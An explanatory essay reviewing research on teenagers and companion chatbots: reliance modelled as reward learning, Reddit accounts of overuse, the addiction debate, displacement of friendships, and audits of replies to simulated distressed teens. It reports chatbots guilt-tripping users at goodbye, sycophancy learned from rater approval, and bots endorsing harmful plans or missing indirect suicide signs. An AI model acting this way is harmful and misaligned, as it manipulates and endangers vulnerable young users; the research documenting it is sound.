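V is the reward a person expects, R is the reward they get, and α (alpha) is the learning rate, between 0 and 1. The prediction error is R − V. After each experience, the person adds α times this error to their expectation. R can be money or food, but according to *Developmental Changes in Learning*, it can also stand for a smile or a compliment.

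Suppose that a teenager opens a new chatbot expecting nothing (V = 0), and that every reply is approving (R = 1). With α = 0.3, the first reply raises V to 0.3. The error is now 0.7, so the second reply adds 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 and V reaches 0.51. With a lower learning rate, the expectation builds up more slowly:

| Approving replies so far | V when α = 0.3 | V when α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
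| 1 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 0.27 |
| 4 | 0.76 | 0.34 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.41 |

A high learning rate also makes people quicker to give up, so it is different from being hooked. If the sixth reply is cold (R = 0), V falls from 0.83 to 0.58 in the fast learner but only from 0.41 to 0.37 in the slow one. da Silva Pinho and colleagues make the same point about Instagram, where a user with a high rate should post more eagerly when likes are plentiful and lose interest sooner when they become scarce.

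The rates of 0.3 and 0.1 are illustrative, not measured in teenagers and adults. The average rate for teenagers on Instagram was 0.0009, but that rate is for adjusting the time between posts and is on a different scale. Even in the laboratory, learning rates depend on the task. Nussenbaum and Hartley (2019) reviewed a decade of such studies and found no consistent change in learning rates with age. One likely reason is that the best rate depends on the situation. Quick updating helps when a friend's mood changes from hour to hour, but it causes mistakes when the differences are just noise. A teenager's learning rate for likes may therefore be a poor guide to how fast they learn from a chatbot.

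The rule also leaves out much of what matters in a conversation. It describes what a person expects, but a separate model is needed to explain how they act on that expectation, given their self-control, the effort involved and their alternatives. It treats R as fixed, although a teenager who notices that the chatbot praises everyone may stop valuing the praise. People can also tire of a reward they fully expect. And a teenager may return to a chatbot mainly because it relieves loneliness or panic. Psychologists call this negative reinforcement, in which a behaviour becomes more likely because it takes away something unpleasant. The rule can count relief as a reward, but then R depends on how bad the teenager felt beforehand, which the equation does not include.

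### How design features could affect the learning

*The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier work on features that may encourage overuse, including agreeable and unpredictable replies, notifications, and text that appears on the screen immediately. The learning rule suggests how some of these features could encourage overuse, though the predictions below are inferences, not results from teenagers using chatbots.

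A sycophantic chatbot gives approval reliably. Dagnino, Fante and colleagues (2026), in *Addicted, attached, or just delegating*, trace sycophancy back to early companion apps such as Replika, which offered unconditional validation and rarely challenged the user. Reliable approval pushes V towards 1 and the prediction error towards 0, so the teenager comes to count on the chatbot's praise but is less and less surprised by it. If the praise then stops, the prediction error is large and negative, so a chatbot that suddenly turns cold after an update could be more upsetting than one that was never warm.

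Replies that vary in quality continue to surprise. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same message can get a touching reply one day and a dull one the next. If half the replies are worth 1 and half are worth 0, the expected reward V stays near 0.5, and every reply is noticeably better or worse than expected. Animals trained with unpredictable rewards often keep trying long after the rewards stop, and slot machines also pay out unpredictably. But a person may keep talking to a chatbot simply because they like the story.

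Many apps also let users regenerate an answer, or ask the model for another version of its last reply. A teenager who doesn't like what a character said can keep tapping until a better reply appears. On Instagram, another chance at approval requires posting a new photo and waiting for other people to respond. da Silva Pinho and colleagues include this effort in their model as a limit on how often people post. Regenerating a reply takes almost no effort. Shen and colleagues use the name "AI Genie" for the broader experience of getting exactly what one wants with minimal effort, and they consider it central to how users become dependent.

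Notifications reach users while they are doing something else. A sound or message that regularly comes before a reward can itself become attractive, so a note from a favourite character could bring a teenager back to a conversation they had not been thinking about. This effect should be strongest in teenagers who already expect a lot from the chatbot, and close to zero in those who tried it once and found it boring.

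### Emotional appeals at goodbye

Some chatbots discourage users from leaving. In 2025, according to Shen and colleagues, Character.AI warned people who were deleting their accounts that they would lose "the love that we shared" along with their chats. Characters may do something similar in conversation. Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, analysed Reddit posts that appeared to come from teenagers. One user described a character that acted upset whenever they said they would be away for a while. Another user felt guilty about pursuing someone at school because doing so seemed to hurt the chatbot, even though they knew the chatbot was not real.

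De Freitas and colleagues (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, examined how popular companion apps replied to 1,200 goodbyes and found emotional manipulation in more than a third of the replies. They sorted it into six tactics, including making the user feel guilty, hinting at something the user would miss, and writing as though the character were physically holding the user back. In experiments with 3,300 US adults, manipulative farewells increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times compared with neutral ones.

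People stayed out of curiosity and anger rather than enjoyment, and some participants wrote back to protest. The same tactics made people feel manipulated and more inclined to abandon the app, so a company that uses them may lose customers in exchange for a few more minutes of use. This process differs from learning to expect praise and does not depend on unusual sensitivity to reward.

All the participants were adults, so the study doesn't show how teenagers would react. Teenagers might give in more easily because they worry about hurting or losing a friend, or they might find the appeals ridiculous. Many of the young Character.AI users whom Blake and colleagues observed treated their characters as material for a story, and to them a character who begs them to stay could just be a plot twist. But the posts about guilt show that some teenagers take such appeals seriously.

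### What teenagers describe on Reddit

The most detailed descriptions of overuse come from teenagers who sought help for it. For *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives*, Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues (2026) searched the Character.AI forum on Reddit for posts from January 2023 to April 2025 that contained words such as "addict", "obsess", "quit" and "unhealthy". They used a language model to select posts whose writers seemed to be aged 13 to 17, then checked the selection by hand. This left 318 posts from 291 accounts.

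They compared the posts with a widely used list of six components of behavioural addiction by the psychologist Mark Griffiths. Conflict means that the activity clashes with the rest of a person's life or with their own wishes. Salience means that it dominates their thoughts. Tolerance means needing more of it for the same effect, withdrawal means feeling bad without it, relapse means returning after trying to stop, and mood modification means using it to change how one feels. These are some of the experiences the researchers counted under each component:

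| Component | What the teenager described | Posts (of 318) |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict | Frustration at using Character.AI too much | 60 (19%) |
| Conflict | Putting it before everything else | 40 (13%) |
| Salience | Strong attachment to characters | 43 (14%) |
| Withdrawal | Being upset by updates that removed or restricted features | 22 (7%) |
| Withdrawal | Still thinking about it after quitting | 5 (2%) |
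| Relapse | Quitting and coming back | 15 (5%) |
| Mood modification | Using it to feel better | 13 (4%) |
| Tolerance | Casual use that became serious | 13 (4%) |
| Tolerance | Needing more time or deeper involvement | 5 (2%) |

Some of the behaviour was extreme. One teenager spent 89 hours on the site in a week. Another skipped classes to use it, and a third described lying in bed, missing meals and losing sleep while absorbed in stories with the bots. Several repeatedly deleted the app and reinstalled it when they felt low. This suggests that relief from distress can bring teenagers back even when they no longer enjoy the conversations.

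The match with addiction is weaker than the six headings suggest. People are often annoyed by software updates, so annoyance at one need not be withdrawal. Use that begins casually and becomes serious could be tolerance or a growing hobby. The clearest sign of withdrawal, thinking about the bots after quitting, and the clearest sign of tolerance, needing more time with them, each appeared in only five posts. The true numbers could be higher, since nobody had asked the writers about their symptoms and a frightened 14-year-old may not mention them all.

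The larger study, by Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, began with 895,600 posts from 260 Reddit communities. Several rounds of filtering left 17,053 quotations from 3,930 posts by 3,523 users. About 1,730 of the posts dealt with problems such as guilt, harm to schoolwork, excessive screen time and loss of control, and 844 described emotional dependence that affected relationships or wellbeing. A post could count under several themes. One user had given up sleep, schoolwork and contact with people while using a chatbot almost daily. Another had a panic attack after waking to find the site unavailable. A third was doing well in hard classes but took no pleasure in it because they were thinking about the chatbot while the teacher spoke.

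The 44% figure (1,730 of 3,930) can't tell us how common such harms are among teenage users, because both teams filtered for words associated with attachment, distress or overuse and so were bound to find a lot of all three. Teenagers who use chatbots without trouble have little reason to post about it, and those who are too absorbed to see a problem may not post either. The writers' ages are also uncertain. In the larger study, a language model inferred age from clues such as mentions of parents and exams. Of the posts it labelled as teenagers', 95% matched the reference labels, but nobody verified the writers' actual ages.

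The posts are also weak evidence of cause. One teenager wrote that they went from using the chatbot occasionally to using it daily as they became depressed. The chatbot may have worsened the depression, eased it or made little difference, and a post written afterwards cannot show which.

### The dispute over calling it addiction

Researchers disagree about whether to call this pattern an addiction. Shen and colleagues do, because they recognised symptoms of other addictions in 334 Reddit posts and comments from users of all ages. They distinguish escapist role-play, attachment to an artificial companion, and "epistemic rabbit holes", in which a user cannot stop asking questions. Approval is an obvious reward in a relationship with a companion, but curiosity alone could sustain the questions.

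Shen and colleagues also report the reply from critics, who say there is too little evidence that people suffer negative consequences or become unable to function, and who worry about treating an ordinary enthusiasm as an illness. Namvarpour and colleagues take a middle position in their study of the 318 posts. They use Griffiths's six components to organise what teenagers wrote but prefer the word "overreliance", although the teenagers often wrote "addicted".

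There has been a similar argument about gaming. The World Health Organization's disease classification, ICD-11, now includes gaming disorder. A diagnosis requires that people lose control over gaming, give it priority over other interests and daily activities, and continue despite negative consequences, typically for 12 months. Long hours alone are not enough. There is no equivalent diagnosis for chatbots, and a Reddit post rarely contains enough information to apply the gaming criteria by analogy.

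Surveys have not settled the matter, partly because researchers use the same words for different things. Dagnino and colleagues reviewed 37 studies of problematic AI use found in a July 2025 search. Some researchers used "dependence" and "addiction" as synonyms, while others reserved "addiction" for more severe harm. Some studies were about students who let AI do their thinking, which is a different problem from needing a chatbot for comfort. Most studies surveyed people only once, and 20 of the 37 surveyed university students, though the largest sample was 3,843 adolescents.

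Dagnino and colleagues regrouped the studies by what their questionnaires measured and found that compulsive use was associated with depression, loneliness, social anxiety and low self-esteem. Compulsive use was also more common in younger people and in males. As with Gallup's finding about loneliness, these links do not show what causes what. Studies that follow the same teenagers over time could help to determine this.

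The Reddit posts are enough to reject the most sceptical version of the critics' case, because a teenager who skips classes to use a chatbot, tries to stop and cannot is suffering a real consequence, whatever we call it. But we cannot tell from the posts how many teenagers are in that position, how long it lasts or whether the chatbot caused it. The term "emotional dependence" describes what these teenagers report without assuming that they have a disorder. It means that a person relies on a chatbot to manage their feelings so heavily that they become distressed without it or lose control over their use.

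The choice of term can affect how adults respond. If the chatbot's rewards are the main problem, reducing exposure, for example with daily limits, should help. If a teenager is using it to make up for a lack of company, taking it away leaves that need unmet. Some of the posts fit the second description. In 18 of the 318, teenagers said their use had fallen after they made friends, started a relationship or became busy with other things. One saw no reason to role-play with a bot after getting a boyfriend.

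## How chatbot friendship bears on learning to get along with peers

Some of the teenagers who posted about overusing Character.AI lost interest in it once they made friends or found a partner. This suggests social compensation, in which the chatbot fills a gap in their offline lives. Critics of companion chatbots worry more about social displacement, in which users give a chatbot time or confidences they would otherwise have given to people. A teenager who loses that contact may also lose practice in getting along with others, just when friendships are becoming more important.

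### Why peers matter more in adolescence

Peer orientation is the adolescent shift of attention, trust and concern about status from parents to people of the same age. *Temptations of friends*, a study of how adolescents respond to their best friends, links it to changes in brain and behaviour that give priority to friendships and romantic relationships. Adolescents also spend more time with peers than children do and are more sensitive to acceptance and rejection, according to *Adolescent and adult risk-taking in virtual social contexts*. The shift makes practical sense because a 15-year-old's friends, rivals and possible partners mostly come from the same few hundred people at school, and falling out with them can make every school day unpleasant.

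Much of the experimental evidence concerns risk-taking. Gardner and Steinberg (2005), in *Peer influence on risk taking, risk preference, and risky decision making*, gave 306 people two questionnaires about risk and a computer driving game. The participants were aged 13 to 16, 18 to 22, or 24 and older, and the researchers randomly assigned them to take part alone or with two others of the same age. In the youngest group, those with peers took about twice as many risks in the game as those who played alone. Among 18- to 22-year-olds, those with peers took about 50% more risks, while among those 24 and older, the presence of peers made little difference.

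Chein, Steinberg and colleagues scanned the brains of adolescents, young adults and adults during a simulated driving game. The presence of peers made teenagers more sensitive to rewards (Temple University, *Study finds presence of peers heightens teen sensitivity to rewards*, 2011), which fits the dual-systems account.

Later experiments have not always found the same effect. *Is the Peer Presence Effect on Heightened Adolescent Risky Decision-Making*, a study of 327 early and middle adolescents, calls the results inconsistent and notes that the vast majority of earlier studies did not consider whether boys and girls react differently. But teenagers do yield to other people's opinions more than adults. In *Social Influence on Risk Perception During Adolescence*, 563 people rated how risky various everyday situations were, saw how a group of teenagers or adults had supposedly rated them,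 and then rated them again. People of all ages moved towards the group's ratings, but the younger they were, the further they moved.

A character on a screen can have a similar influence. Nagata, Hur and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, review research in which adolescents took more risks when an avatar encouraged them to and fewer when it discouraged them. A chatbot might therefore influence a teenager for good or ill, as a friend does, but an avatar in an experiment is very different from a companion that a teenager has talked to for months.

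### The displacement argument

The argument that chatbots harm social development has four steps:

1. Teenagers learn social skills partly from friction with their peers.
2. A companion chatbot offers company without that friction.
3. Time with the chatbot replaces time with peers.
4. Heavy users therefore end up with weaker social skills.

Ha and colleagues make a version of this argument in *The Lancet Child & Adolescent Health*. They call the problem "relational displacement", according to Arizona State University's *AI companionship poses risks for teen development, study shows*. Two of the five writers are high-school students aged 16 and 17.

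Neugnot-Cerioli argues that adolescents learn from friction through prediction error. For example, a boy might tease a friend about a new haircut, expecting a laugh, but the friend stops speaking to him. The surprise gives the boy a reason to revise his beliefs about his friend and hold back the next joke. If he apologises and the friend forgives him, he also learns that a friendship can survive a quarrel.

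This account draws on research into how adolescents learn from feedback and on the views of the experts Neugnot-Cerioli consulted. It does not specify how much friction a teenager needs, and more is not always better. *Adolescent and adult risk-taking in virtual social contexts* notes that sensitivity to rejection can contribute to depression, anxiety and self-harm. A teenager whom classmates shut out also experiences plenty of friction but has little chance to repair those relationships. The claim is most convincing for ordinary disagreements between people who want to stay friends.

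Chatbots tend to avoid such disagreements. Nagata and colleagues cite research in which a single interaction with a sycophantic AI left people more convinced that they were right and less willing to accept responsibility for a conflict with someone else. A chatbot like that could talk the boy out of apologising. Teenagers told Ha's team about seeking validation from a chatbot after arguing with a partner.

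Some chatbots are less agreeable. Some young Character.AI users wanted their villains to stay villainous, and both chatbots in Kim and colleagues' experiment encouraged the student to talk to classmates. But a user can regenerate a hurtful reply or delete the character that sent it, while a student who hurts a friend will still see that friend at school the next day.

Ha and colleagues also describe a possible harm that could occur even if teenagers spend just as much time with friends. A teenager who gets instant, approving answers from a chatbot may come to expect the same from friends and partners, and take it badly when they disagree or reply slowly. The researchers call this "maladaptive relational learning". It is plausible, but they present it as a concern to investigate, not a measured effect.

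### Whether chatbots take time away from people

The best evidence that chatbots reduce contact with people comes from adults. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes an experiment from the economic research network CESifo with 12,365 French adults. For 28 days, half of them held personal conversations with AI chatbots while the rest went about their normal lives. The chatbot group found the conversations pleasant but, compared with the other group, became lonelier and less satisfied with life, ate more meals alone and spent less time in person with friends and family.

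The researchers decided who would chat, which makes this stronger evidence than a survey. But the control group had no comparable task, so part of the effect might come from writing about one's own life each day rather than from the chatbot.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, examined whether chatbot use replaced time with other people among those who had chosen to use a chatbot. They surveyed 1,182 adult users of Character.AI, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. In the second survey, heavier users reported spending less time with people in person, and those who spent less time with people had lower wellbeing.

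Zhang and colleagues conclude that reduced in-person contact mainly explains the link between chatbot use and lower wellbeing, but by their own estimates it accounts for the smaller part. Using chatbots one standard deviation more intensively was associated with wellbeing about 0.02 standard deviations lower through in-person contact and about 0.06 lower apart from it, though the larger estimate was not statistically significant. Because the researchers asked about in-person time only in the second survey, they cannot tell whether people withdrew after taking up the chatbot or had fewer people to see all along.

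The results may not apply to teenagers, who spend the school day among peers whatever they do at home. A chatbot would mainly take up time on evenings and weekends or time spent messaging, and it might replace television or sleep rather than time with friends. De Freitas (2026) notes in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* that in the 2025 Common Sense Media survey, a third had at some time chosen an AI companion over a person for an important or serious conversation. This need not be a habit, and in the organisation's 2026 survey few children said they would go to a chatbot first with a personal problem.

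AI can displace contact with peers even when teenagers don't use it for companionship. Some of the young people who spoke to Ha's team mentioned asking AI, rather than a classmate, for homework help. Each request is trivial, but asking for help is one way teenagers get to know people outside their own circle.

There is hardly any direct evidence for the last step of the argument, that less contact with peers weakens social skills. Researchers have mostly measured loneliness and wellbeing, not the ability to settle a disagreement or notice that a friend is upset. Ha is recruiting 300 adolescents and their romantic partners for an 18-month study that will use data from their phones. It should help show how digital conversations affect their relationships.

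### Compensation and rehearsal

Defenders of companion chatbots can accept that teenagers learn from friction with peers and still doubt that chatbots do much harm, because many of the teenagers who rely on them may have few friendships for a chatbot to displace. Surveys are consistent with this. The University of Ottawa's *uOttawa study finds AI use for emotional support may signal youth distress* reports on 39,761 Ontario students in grades 4 to 12, of whom 21% had turned to a chatbot for help with feelings or relationships. Of those who had, 57.7% met the researchers' criteria for serious emotional problems, compared with 29.2% of the other students. The chatbot users were also lonelier and felt less that they mattered to other people.

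Serious emotional problems were still 26% more common among students who used AI for emotional support after the researchers adjusted for demographics, loneliness, sense of mattering and use of AI for schoolwork. The students were surveyed only once, so it is unclear whether the problems or the AI use came first. Kim and colleagues found that adolescents who preferred the affectionate chatbot reported more stress and anxiety, but it is also unclear whether the distress or the preference came first.

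Ha and colleagues expect the greatest benefits for teenagers who are rural, disabled or LGBTQIA+, or who cannot easily see a counsellor. A gay teenager in a small town, for example, may know nobody who could answer a question about coming out, but can get an answer from a chatbot without anyone at school knowing. In Ontario, gender-diverse and racialised students were more likely than male or white students to seek emotional support from AI, but this does not show that they benefited from it.

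Chatbots might also help teenagers practise social skills. De Freitas reports that 18% of teenagers in the 2025 survey used AI companions to practise social interaction. *What Parents Can See* (Berkane, Bischops and colleagues, 2026) collected Reddit accounts from a teenager who said they felt less nervous in person after trying out small talk and flirting in a dating simulator, and from some parents of autistic children and children with ADHD who saw value in conversation without social pressure. Such accounts were rare, and only 8 of 1,489 posts from teenage communities mentioned practising social skills as a benefit.

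Rehearsing with a chatbot would be most useful for opening lines and difficult announcements, which a teenager can plan in advance. It is less obviously useful for the rest of the conversation, because a chatbot is patient and a nervous classmate may not be. A teenager who gains the confidence to start a conversation will then get the harder practice from people, but one who finds the rehearsal pleasant enough to stop there will miss that practice.

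### A chatbot compared with a fellow student

Li and colleagues (2026), at the University of British Columbia, ran the trial whose participants were closest in age to teenagers. According to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*, they randomly assigned 296 first-semester university students to one of three daily activities for two weeks. Some texted another first-year student they did not know, some chatted with "Sam", a chatbot the researchers had built to behave like a caring friend, and some wrote a one-sentence journal entry. All of them used Discord and completed a standard loneliness questionnaire before the study and on day 15.

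Only the students who texted another person became less lonely. Talking to the chatbot, Sam, reduced loneliness no more than journaling did, although students reported less negative mood after talking to Sam than after writing an entry. The students who texted a person were also the most likely to continue after the study ended.

Sam expressed more sympathy than the human partners did, but students were more likely to offer sympathy in return to a person. Li suggests that people feel less lonely when they can support someone else as well as receive support, and that a chatbot gives them no chance to support someone else. This remains a hypothesis because the researchers did not vary how much support the students could give.

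De Freitas points out that some commercial chatbots do appeal for care. A character that acts hurt when the user leaves may make the user feel needed. He argues that people could then give a chatbot the concern they would have shown to friends, and that adolescents may be especially prone to this because their social sensitivity develops ahead of their impulse control. If he is right, a chatbot that asked for sympathy might be better than Sam at making students feel that they mattered, but it might also draw more of their concern away from their friends.

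He also raises two problems with the trial. The human pairs had met briefly in person before they started texting, and it is unclear whether Sam remembered earlier conversations. Part of the benefit may also have come from the prospect of a real friendship, since fellow students could sit together in lectures. That would be a flaw in an experiment on the effect of text messages alone, but the comparison fairly reflects what a teenager gives up by talking to a chatbot instead of a classmate.

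In some of De Freitas's own experiments, an AI companion relieved loneliness about as well as a conversation with a human stranger. These results can be reconciled with Li's because the relief was momentary and, although it recurred over a week of daily use, did not build up. Li also told 404 Media that people feel better immediately after talking to a chatbot. A teenager could therefore get comfort from a chatbot every evening and still be just as lonely at the end of term.

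No student in Li's trial had to give up a friend to talk to Sam, so the result is not evidence that chatbots displace friends. It does give an idea of what students would lose if that happened. The researchers caution that they did not find that chatbots make people lonelier. Dunn, the senior researcher, adds that students have many opportunities to meet people and that more isolated people might benefit more. De Freitas cites a six-week trial with a more favourable result, in which college students who used a wellness-oriented companion became less lonely and felt more connected to their university than students who received nothing.

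### Three weeks with Replika

Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, randomly assigned 183 adults to chat with Replika or play word games such as Wordle for at least 10 minutes a day over 21 days. They found little overall effect of any kind. The word-game group gave them a comparison without a chatbot, which was missing from the four-week trial of 981 adults in Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*.

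Among the 155 people who finished, the two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, in social health (a score that covers belonging and satisfaction with time spent with others), or in how they thought the activity had affected their relationships. But with fewer than 80 people in each group, the trial could easily have missed a small benefit or harm. The participants were 34 years old on average, and 10 minutes a day is far less than the hours some teenagers describe on Reddit.

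The groups did differ in how much they wanted company. After a week, Replika users averaged 1.95 on a five-point scale of wanting company, support or someone to talk to, and the word-game players averaged 1.46. The gap was similar after two weeks but had disappeared by day 21. Talking to Replika may have made people keener to see friends, or it may have left them unsatisfied, but the scale doesn't show which.

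The more people wanted company at the start, the more human they later found Replika (a correlation of 0.40), but lonelier people did not find it more human. Those who saw it as more human also believed it had helped their relationships more, but their social health scores were not reliably different. The scores may have missed real benefits, or people may have credited the chatbot with helping because they liked it.

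### Which comes first, loneliness or the chatbot

Researchers can survey the same people repeatedly to get some idea of whether loneliness leads to chatbot use or chatbot use leads to loneliness. They test whether each predicts more of the other in the next survey. This shows which change tends to come first, but something else, such as a quarrel or a new job, could still cause both.

Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed adults in the UK, the US, Canada and Australia every four months for a year. Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, reports that the participants' average age was 40 and that 26% to 30% used chatbots for social purposes at any one time. Nagata and colleagues describe a study that followed Chinese adolescents and measured anxiety, depression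 and dependence on AI. The table compares the results with those of Zhang and colleagues' study of Character.AI users.

| Study | People | Did feeling worse predict later chatbot use? | Did chatbot use predict feeling worse later? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folk and Dunn, one question on emotional isolation | 2,149 adults | Yes | Yes |
| Folk and Dunn, broader measure of social connection | The same adults | Yes | No |
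| Chinese study, via Nagata and colleagues | Adolescents | Yes, for dependence on AI | No |
| Zhang and colleagues | 439 adults | Not reported | Not directly |

The evidence that unhappy or isolated people turn to chatbots is more consistent than the evidence that chatbots make them feel worse. Folk and Dunn found signs that isolation and chatbot use reinforce each other, but only when they measured isolation with a single question. A single question may detect a feeling that a broad measure dilutes, but it may also be noisier. Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory and advise caution.

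Among the adolescents, the desire for escape and social connection helped explain why anxious and depressed participants became more dependent on AI, as the compensation account predicts. The study comes closest to a direct test of that account in adolescents, but it did not measure friendships or social skills, and dependence on AI can include relying on it for schoolwork. Nagata and colleagues describe the longitudinal evidence on adolescents as especially limited.

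Chatbots might also comfort a student while making them more anxious around other people. *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* surveyed students three times. Those who felt more supported by chatbots in the first survey were more anxious about social interaction in the second, and this anxiety predicted greater loneliness in the third. Yet feeling supported by a chatbot in the second survey also predicted less loneliness in the third.

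### What parents and teenagers think is lost

Parents and teenagers raise displacement about equally often but mean different things by it. Berkane and colleagues compared posts from two teenage and six parenting communities on Reddit, all concerning young people's use of AI companions. Displacement came up in 131 of the 1,489 teenage posts (8.8%) and 13 of the 139 parenting posts (9.4%).

The parents mostly worried that their children would stop confiding in them. One warned others, "give your kid ChatGPT, and they'll go to it instead of you". Another asked why a child would bring anything to a parent, who might refuse, when a companion never will. A few feared that a child would become more introverted, but the parents said much less about children losing friends.

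Teenagers described losing contact with parents, friends and partners. One no longer interacted with real people. Another didn't tell parents or friends anything, "only ChatGPT", because it was easier to talk to. A third felt in competition with Character.AI for a girlfriend's attention, so displacement can also affect people who don't use a chatbot themselves.

The numbers are rough. Thirteen posts are too few to represent parents, and many of the parents who posted were writing about younger children. People also often post in parenting communities because something has gone wrong. A language model sorted the posts, and it agreed only moderately with human readers on displacement.

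Berkane and colleagues attribute many of the differences between the groups to what parents can see. Parents notice late-night use and explicit messages, but a conversation about a fight with a friend looks like any other. Comfort and companionship were mentioned as a benefit in 27% of the teenage posts but only 5% of the parenting posts. The parents mostly responded to chatbot use by restricting or monitoring it. A parent who deletes the app for fear that it is replacing friends may not know whether the child was using it instead of seeing friends or turning to it after falling out with them.

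## Why chatbots give teenagers harmful replies, and what safeguards change

Researchers have studied how chatbots reply to teenagers in distress mainly by using simulated teenagers. They have found that chatbots usually react to explicit talk of suicide but often miss indirect signs of danger, and that some approve of plainly bad ideas. Companies have added safeguards, such as crisis-line numbers and alerts for parents, but outsiders have tested only some of them.

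### How harmful replies arise

One cause of harmful replies is sycophancy, which models can learn from training on people's ratings. Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026), in *Technological folie à deux*, call this a proxy failure. The developer wants replies that are good for people in the long run but trains the model on a simpler measure, whether a rater liked the reply. A rater can like a comforting answer even when it is the wrong one. In one experiment they cite, training meant to make chatbots more empathetic also made them more likely to promote conspiracy theories and accept users' false beliefs.

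A chatbot also adapts to the role that the conversation gives it. If a persona prompt describes a devoted boyfriend, a warning about the user's safety would be out of character. The user's messages have a similar effect because the model continues the whole conversation. Suspicious messages make suspicious replies more likely. Dohnány and colleagues simulated 300 conversations between two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, one playing a chatbot and the other a user whose level of paranoia varied between conversations. Over ten turns, each side's paranoia increased the other's. No people took part, and the researchers had told some of the chatbots to reinforce paranoia, so the simulation shows that such a loop is possible but not how often it occurs.

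Long conversations give the loop more time to develop. OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that its safeguards may "degrade" during them, according to ConsumerAffairs' *ChatGPT may alert authorities when it detects suicidal thoughts in minors*. Companies can easily miss this before release because they often test with short simulated conversations, while real ones can go on for days.

Chatbots also give harmful replies when they miss hints. A girl might mention in separate messages that she isn't sleeping, has stopped seeing friends and doesn't care about her exam results any more. Filters that look for explicit statements about suicide would not flag these messages. Many models now write out some reasoning before they reply, and *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used another model to examine it. When a simulated teenager's opening message contained a detail that clinicians had marked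 as important, the reasoning almost always mentioned it, but in 30% of cases did not treat it as a sign of danger.

Recognising a risk helped little unless the model also planned every step needed to respond to it. Replies failed the test 66% of the time when the model's reasoning missed the risk, 58% when it noted the risk but left out some necessary steps, and 14% when it included them all. When models deliberately skipped a step, it was nearly always because the teenager had already refused help.

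### Ten bots and three fictional teenagers

In *The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents*, Clark (2025) posed as three teenagers: a depressed 15-year-old girl, a 16-year-old boy in a manic episode and a 14-year-old boy in trouble with the law. Each asked ten bots to approve two bad ideas. The bots included ChatGPT and Gemini acting as therapists, several therapy apps, two Character.AI characters and the companions Replika and Nomi. In conversations of 15 to 30 minutes, Clark praised the bots for being helpful and pressed them to take a position. He counted only explicit support as an endorsement.

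| Proposal | Bots that endorsed it (of 10) |
|---|---|
| Stay in her bedroom for a month with no human contact | 9 |
| Drop out of high school | 4 |
| A veiled plan for suicide | 3 |
| Go on a date with a 24-year-old teacher | 3 |
| Take a knife to school for protection | 1 |
| Try cocaine | 0 |

Clark reports that the chatbots endorsed proposals in 19 of 60 opportunities, or 32%, although the numbers in the table add up to 20. Nearly half of the endorsements were for the proposal to spend a month in the bedroom, and without it the share falls to 22%. Nomi endorsed five of the six proposals, Replika three, and ChatGPT and Gemini one each.

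All ten bots responded immediately to explicit talk of suicide or violence. The three that supported the girl's veiled plan apparently did not detect what she meant. Six of the ten did not suggest that the 14-year-old tell an adult about the teacher.

This was a small pilot study. Clark chose the bots himself, and the same message can get a different reply on another day, so the ranking of individual bots is unreliable. The products have also changed since he published the results in August 2025.

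### Larger and newer audits

In November 2025, Common Sense Media and a Stanford laboratory published an audit of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI. The tests took four months and included versions such as ChatGPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, according to Klein's *Teens Should Steer Clear of Using AI Chatbots for Mental Health* (2025). Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025) credits the chatbots with better handling of explicit suicide and self-harm content but concludes that they cannot safely deal with the full range of mental health conditions. Harrison Dupré's *Fundamentally Unsafe* quotes a passage saying that their performance "degraded dramatically" in longer conversations. The auditors rated the risk "unacceptable", which is an expert judgement rather than a failure rate.

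Mock and colleagues, from Stanford University and the testing company Vals AI, ran a much larger test. Clinicians wrote 106 scenarios about teenagers aged 13 to 17, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra played the teenager for up to 20 exchanges. At certain points the researchers copied the conversation and continued each copy differently, so that the teenager accepted help in one copy and declined it in another. A second model graded the resulting 32,555 conversations with 18 chatbots against 22 safety criteria.

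The researchers tested every chatbot with and without a "teen-aware" prompt. The prompt gave the user's age range and told the model to put safety first, avoid romance and emotional dependence, and encourage support from real people.

| What the chatbot got wrong | Failures without the prompt | Failures with it |
|---|---|---|
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 54% | 15% |
| Crossing a romantic or sexual boundary | 26% | 5% |
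| Helping with substance misuse | 56% | 22% |
| Not responding to indirect signs of suicide risk | 52% | 52% |
| All 22 criteria | 43.3% | 24.9% |

The prompt greatly reduced behaviour that it explicitly discouraged, but it could not make a model detect a hint. The improvement on emotional dependence was also partial. With the prompt, 67% of the results met only part of the criterion and another 15% failed.

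Failure rates varied widely by model. Without the prompt, they ranged from 14.0% for GPT-6.1 Sol to 62.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. With it, they ranged from 7.5% for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 to 43.6% for Gemini 3.6 Flash.

Chatbots failed more often when the simulated teenager kept pushing after a refusal. Without the prompt, failures rose by about 12 percentage points both for help with substance misuse and for diagnosing mental illness. The prompt reduced the increase to 4 points for substance misuse, but only to about 10 for diagnosing mental illness.

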